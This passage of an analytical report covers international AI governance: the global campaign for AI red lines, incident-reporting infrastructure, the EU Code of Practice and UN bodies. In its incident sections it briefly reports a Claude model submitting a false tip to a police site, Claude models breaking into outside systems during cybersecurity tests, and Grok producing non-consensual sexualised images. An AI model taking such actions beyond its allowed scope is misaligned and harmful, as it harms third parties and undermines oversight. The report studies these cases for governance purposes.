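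They agreed more broadly on how to implement red lines. Most thought a treaty was too ambitious for now and preferred to put red lines into public procurement, financing terms, sector regulations and model laws that countries could adapt. For weapons of mass destruction, several wanted to use court rulings to apply the existing biological, chemical and nuclear treaties to AI, because new negotiations might produce something weaker. They also discussed licensing private organisations to test frontier models against government safety requirements. Developers whose models failed could lose their operating licences.

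This advice differs considerably from the campaign's demand for an enforceable international agreement within about a year. The two are compatible, because national rules can help prepare for a treaty. But the advice suggests that many of the experts present did not expect an agreement by then.

The Future Society then published *How to Set Red Lines in the Real World*, a set of priorities for policymakers, and held an expert workshop in February 2026 on how to make red lines enforceable. According to The Future Society's *International AI Governance*, the workshop took place at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which met at UNESCO in Paris. On 18 February, during the New Delhi summit, the event series AI Safety Connect hosted another workshop on where red lines were already forming. The campaign reports six workshops in total, held in five countries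 within six months, and contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries.

According to the campaign, the same six risk domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop. The London list only partly supports this, because it covers all six but adds critical infrastructure and human rights. It is also doubtful that the domains surfaced independently, since the workshops built on a campaign that had already published its own examples. It is also much easier to agree that cyberattacks belong on the list than to agree on which cyber tools to ban.

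### Objections

Journalists immediately criticised the call as vague. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* pointed out that the call contained no specific policy prescriptions and left governments to choose the red lines. The organisers confirm that they endorse no specific red lines. They say scientists and diplomats have to work out the definitions together, and they offer examples of the kind of limit they mean.

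That division of labour is reasonable for an opening statement, and it probably helped attract such a varied group of signatories. It also limits what their signatures prove, since people could sign with different bans in mind, as survey respondents could when they answered. More than a month after the launch, the research agenda *AI Red Lines* still listed drafting precise language for treaties and national laws as work to do, although it pointed to outside drafts that others could adapt.

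The complaint about arbitrary thresholds is less damaging. Speed limits are arbitrary too, since nothing special happens at exactly 50 kilometres per hour, but they still save lives because police can measure speed. Measurement is harder for AI. The London participants suggested comparing the performance of people alone, people with AI help, and AI alone on a dangerous task. The difference would give regulators a number, though they would still have to choose a cutoff. The participants also warned that limits based on computing power go out of date as developers learn to get the same abilities with less of it.

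Existing company policies offer a starting point for red lines. The campaign cites OpenAI's rule that it will halt development of a model above a critical level of cyber ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Participants in London thought regulators could begin by measuring whether companies follow such rules. This would address part of Iliadis's complaint, though companies would still be writing the rules themselves.

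Rivalry between states is a harder problem. Participants expected governments and companies to claim exemptions for national security, arguing that winning an AI race against China or another adversary benefits everyone. In response, the campaign points out that states agreed to the nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties during the Cold War, and that inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, which totaled more than 72,000 tonnes.

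These precedents are mixed. The biological weapons treaty has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it. The campaign also cites the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which smaller countries achieved without the largest military powers, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. Because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI models, a similar AI treaty could leave out the most important developers. The chemical weapons treaty is the best model, since it combined broad membership with inspections, but inspectors can count shells and tanks of chemicals more easily than they can check what a company does with its software.

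The exemption problem has already appeared in practice. The campaign counts it as progress that Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the designation, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional.

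US Vice President JD Vance had made the economic objection in his Paris speech. On a panel during the UN meetings, Iliadis herself asked whether red lines would "stop innovation". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, answered that unregulated development is not the same as progress and that people can choose a safer path, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy and signed the call, argues in IEEE's event notice *AI and the Global Call for Red Lines* that with clear limits, developers know where they are free to innovate.

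Russell replied more specifically, calling it "nonsense" that a country must accept uncontrollable AGI in order to get AI for medical diagnosis. He is right that narrow tools can deliver many benefits. But companies now also rely on general-purpose models for programming, research and office work, and according to the OECD.AI post, these systems would probably fail a strict safety case. Narrow bans, such as one on AI launching nuclear weapons, would cost the economy almost nothing, but a strict duty to prove safety in advance could cost it a great deal. Supporters of that duty would do better to argue that the protection justifies the economic cost than to deny the cost.

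### Progress towards the deadline

As of 5 December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the campaign wanted by the end of the year. The organisers had outlined a plan in which states would endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would help define them in July. By December, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing countries would start them. This plan was less ambitious than the call itself, because it would only have started treaty talks by the end of the year.

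The New Delhi declaration contained no red lines. The Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July with delegations from 163 countries, discussed them. IISD reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres named four priorities: red lines, safety, capacity and transparency. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, had urged the co-chairs to reflect red lines in the outcome. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that the UN human rights office and two civil society coalitions also held a consultation on putting red lines into practice.

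The dialogue produced a co-chairs' summary, which is much weaker than an agreement that states negotiate and adopt. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists its recurring themes as unequal access to AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and children, and international cooperation. The list does not include red lines, although some of the themes overlap with proposed ones, especially on children.

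The United States and China, whose cooperation the London participants considered essential for any universal limit on loss of control, began with vaguer commitments. Their leaders had agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but neither government put it in a written statement. Such a commitment would resemble the proposed red line on autonomous weapons, but without a text nobody can tell what either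 country has promised or check whether it complies.

The campaign describes the political trend more favourably. In its account of events since the launch, it says that leaders including Vance and Pope Francis have voiced support for binding international guardrails. Francis died five months before the launch, and Vance's Paris speech suggests that he opposes such guardrails. Binding rules exist regionally, most notably in the EU's AI Act, which bans several uses of AI.

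Two opportunities remained before the deadline. The G20 countries were due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and France held the G7 presidency until the end of the month. The UN Dialogue was not due to meet again until May 2027, in New York.

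## Incident reporting, the EU code and the United Nations

The Future Society promotes red lines for AI as well as institutions that would detect and respond to AI incidents. It argues that the two support each other, because incident records can show where systems are approaching a red line and where governments need a new one.

Iliadis's part in this work is harder to trace than her part in the campaign. Her staff page at The Future Society links to an explainer on AI crises, the 2025 Athens session on serious incidents and a report on safety institutes. It does not link to the institute's 2026 report on incident infrastructure, its work on the EU code or its submissions to the UN, all of which colleagues appear to have led.

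### From incidents to crises

The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, which causes harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. The Future Society's explainer on AI crises explores how an international framework could stop hazards from growing into crises. Crisis management ranked third in the survey Iliadis co-authored.

Much of this preparation is deciding in advance who has authority. In *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a humanitarian worker asks who decides that an incident has become an international emergency. Someone must also speak to the public while false messages circulate, and keep governments in contact if their usual channels fail.

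In a closed session at the London edition of the Athens Roundtable in December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed what such preparation would require. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises the discussion. The recommendations, like those from the parallel session on red lines, had notable support but were not a consensus.

Participants said that incidents mostly come to light through journalists, social media and lawsuits. Investigators often can't tell which system was involved or how someone had modified it. The developer understands the model but doesn't see what happens to the people affected, while the company deploying it has the opposite problem. Their contracts usually stop them from seeing each other's data. Many organisations have response plans that they have never tested, whereas drills are mandatory in aviation and nuclear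 power.

The experts disagreed about what to count as an incident. Some definitions require proven harm, while others include near misses. Some cover only malfunctions, which would exclude a deepfake that a fraudster made with a tool that worked as designed. A broad definition can catch early warnings that a narrow one misses, but it can also bring in so many unimportant reports that the warnings are hard to spot. The report recommends a broad definition with stricter duties for more severe incidents. Companies would have to report severe incidents but could choose whether to report near misses.

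### Four links in a chain

In May 2026 The Future Society published a fuller proposal. Caio Vieira Machado, an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, co-wrote it, according to the center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026). The proposal is for infrastructure distributed across countries, which governments, international bodies and AI companies would use together. The Future Society says its work in this area promotes common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing, early warning and coordinated response.

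Common reporting is the most advanced of the four. The OECD released a reporting framework in early 2025 that supports mandatory and voluntary reports through its AI Incidents Monitor, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Jeanmaire and colleagues, including Iliadis, asked the OECD to expand the monitor for rapid crisis response. The Future Society has also called for a US national database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). But *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) points out that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has no mandate to make companies report incidents.

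To share information securely, the Athens participants wanted to copy the information-sharing centres already used in cybersecurity. These centres receive sensitive reports from competing companies and from governments, then pass on the lessons in anonymised form. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) attributes the success of these centres in finance, energy and healthcare to a durable, trusted structure that combines reporting with day-to-day coordination.

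Early warning requires a rule for deciding which reports other countries need to see. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which Machado also co-authored, sets out such a rule with eight criteria. The rule checks whether AI caused the event, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it can be undone. Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, trigger escalation before anyone has been harmed. In a test on ten incidents, the rule selected five for international coordination and two for a lower-level alert, and discarded three.

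The rule worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause and was much harder to apply to harm that builds up gradually. The chatbot Grok, at its peak, produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, each of which might count as only moderately severe. The rule covered the case by grouping the images. Even so, the case did not reach the "severe" level in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions, so the decision to escalate depended partly on judgement.

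Gomez and colleagues found similar gaps in the law. California's SB 53 sets thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both. EU rules for financial firms are more sensitive because they require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. For continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest issuing an alert when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

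Coordinated response is the least developed stage of handling AI incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rated incident reporting and cross-border exercises as relatively weak in its readiness assessment. Public health is further ahead. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, a multinational simulation that tested how countries share information and mobilise staff in an emergency. The Athens recommendations include similar exercises for AI and emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds.

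### The chain and a false police tip

A minor incident from 2026 illustrates the chain's uses and limits, though neither Iliadis nor The Future Society proposed it as a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the tip ended up in spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic included the case in an October report on unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

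The chain would have done little to speed up detection, because it starts with a report and at first nobody knew there was anything to report. The police had no obvious reason to think that an AI had written the tip. Another Athens recommendation is that companies document internal uses of their most powerful models and let regulators see the records in confidence. This is more relevant here, but it would have helped only if someone had read the records promptly.

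A standard form and a designated recipient could have saved time once Anthropic had found the tip. But the company could still have chosen not to report, because the Athens recommendations make reporting voluntary for events that cause no severe harm. Existing law has the same gap, since the EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm, as do most of California's categories.

Under the rule devised by Gomez and colleagues, the tip would probably have produced an alert. The damage was slight and stayed within one country, but the failure could recur in other systems. A stricter reader might call the failure a loss of developer control, which triggers immediate escalation. But escalation seems unlikely, because Gomez and colleagues' own example of an autonomous agent pursuing a misaligned strategy produced only an alert.

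An alert would mainly have helped other developers, who could have checked whether their test agents had access to live websites. Anthropic already had its own warning, because from 30 July it was disclosing that Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, as it described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Better communication between organisations can't make up for slow internal checks.

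### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

Companies also have good reasons not to report what they find, because disclosure can damage their reputation, expose them to lawsuits and attract regulators. The Athens participants did not think any single incentive would solve this. Harsh penalties encourage companies to hide incidents, mandatory systems can generate paperwork without producing useful lessons, and voluntary systems miss serious harms. Companies also worry that sharing information with competitors could break antitrust law.

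The Future Society therefore recommends legal safe harbours in which companies could share details of incidents and near misses, possibly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws a parallel with competing aircraft manufacturers, which pool accident data. The comparison is encouraging, but voluntary sharing depends much more on companies' honesty in AI than in aviation, because a plane crash is hard to hide, while an AI system can fail inside a company without anyone outside finding out.

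Confidentiality also makes it harder for victims to win compensation, because they usually have to prove that a particular company was negligent, and the evidence is often in that company's files. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made such claims easier to win, but withdrew it in early 2025. A safe harbour should therefore protect the lessons that companies share with one another, without letting them withhold evidence from a court.

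### The network of safety institutes

Governments already have technical experts who could interpret incident reports. In 2024 several governments linked their AI safety institutes in an international network. The Future Society's report *Weaving a Safety Net*, which Iliadis's staff page lists, examined how to structure the network and fit it into the wider system of AI governance. Jeanmaire and colleagues later suggested that the network develop verification standards and crisis response frameworks, and share audit results widely.

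The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety" and suggests a narrower scientific role. At the end of 2025, the Athens recommendations still included a call for the network to help develop compatible standards for incident reports and common protocols for containing incidents, so that work was unfinished.

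Its members also have weak mandates. Governments set up the institutes to give technical support, and companies voluntarily let them test models before release. The Athens report warns that enforcement powers would undermine this relationship. As a result, the institutes can't compel companies to do anything despite having the most expertise, and the regulators with that power often lack the expertise to use it.

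The report's solution is to keep the two roles separate and create formal channels between them. This is sensible but doesn't fully remove the problem, because a company may be less willing to open its models to an institute that it knows will pass its findings to a regulator. Governments could make access a legal duty so that it doesn't depend on goodwill.

### What the EU code took up

The EU has gone furthest in this direction. Its AI Act sets binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. In April 2025, Jeanmaire and colleagues asked for the code to include three things. The European Commission published the final text in July.

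| Request by Jeanmaire and colleagues | What the final code contains |
|---|---|
| Mandatory independent audits, with penalties | Outside evaluators test the models that pose the greatest risks, with exemptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator |
| Strong whistleblower protection | Annual information for staff about the company's protection policy, and no retaliation, both listed as signs of a healthy risk culture |
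| Crisis response protocols | Deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health |

The code only partly meets the request for audits. An evaluation tests what a model can do, whereas an audit of the kind requested in the survey paper would also check whether the company had kept its safety commitments. The code is stronger on incidents, and it goes beyond the Act by requiring companies to report the theft of a model's weights within five days, even if no one has used the stolen model to cause harm. But the reporting deadline doesn't establish what governments should do after they receive a report.

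There is no good evidence that the survey paper influenced any of this. It came out after the third draft of the code, and many other groups were asking for similar measures.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the Act since the same date, which gives staff firmer protection than the code does. It is less clear whether regulators have the resources to use their powers. Jahangir (2026) raised that question in October in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* and discussed renewed calls for a liability law with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

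Iliadis's personal record on the code consists of a short recommendation in a paper with three co-authors. The institute has stayed involved, with a May 2026 memo on the requirement that providers of the most advanced models meet the "state of the art" in safety. According to The Future Society's *Research and Insights*, the memo treats this standard as a process that a wide community of experts moves forward. On that reading, the EU could expect more of companies as outside researchers develop better methods.

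### What the United Nations built

The UN's main source of ideas on AI institutions was an advisory body that the Secretary-General set up in 2023. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists 39 people, including government officials, academics and executives from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. Nobody on the list represents The Future Society, which sent the body recommendations. The Future Society also commented on the General Assembly resolution adopted by consensus in March 2024, which encourages states to regulate AI but does not bind them.

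The advisory body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual report on the evidence about AI's risks and opportunities. The General Assembly's resolution requires these reports to be relevant to policy but not to prescribe it. The panel can't inspect laboratories or make companies hand over data.

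The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member state and also takes input from companies, researchers and civil society. At the July 2026 meeting, the EU called it the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). This open membership matters for countries left out of the OECD and the safety institute network. But the Dialogue can't impose rules, and annual meetings are too infrequent for a government that needs to warn others immediately.

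Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. An office can prepare procedures within its existing mandate, without waiting for a treaty. The procedures could establish whom to call and what information to send, but they would not give the office power over companies.

### The risk of duplication

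Another international body could duplicate the work of the OECD, the EU, the UN and the institute network, but some people still want one. A session at the New Delhi summit discussed an international incident-response centre, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

The Future Society has mostly favoured building on existing institutions. Its overview of the 2025 Roundtable described "significant value" in strengthening existing forums, and the May 2026 proposal is for a distributed system. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) supports that preference. It concludes from its case studies that governance after a crisis works best when it can use institutions, expertise and monitoring that are already in place.

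A distributed system still needs someone to take charge when an incident involves several countries. A company might train a model in one country and run it on servers in another while it causes harm in a third, and each regulator could reasonably expect another to act first. With common forms, the company wouldn't have to file three different reports, but governments would still have to decide who leads the response. They could do this in advance, for example by having the country where the developer is based lead until the affected states agree otherwise.

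By early November 2026, thirty countries and the EU had endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The Future Society responded on 6 November with five practical steps, starting with agreement on rules that governments can verify and the means to check them.
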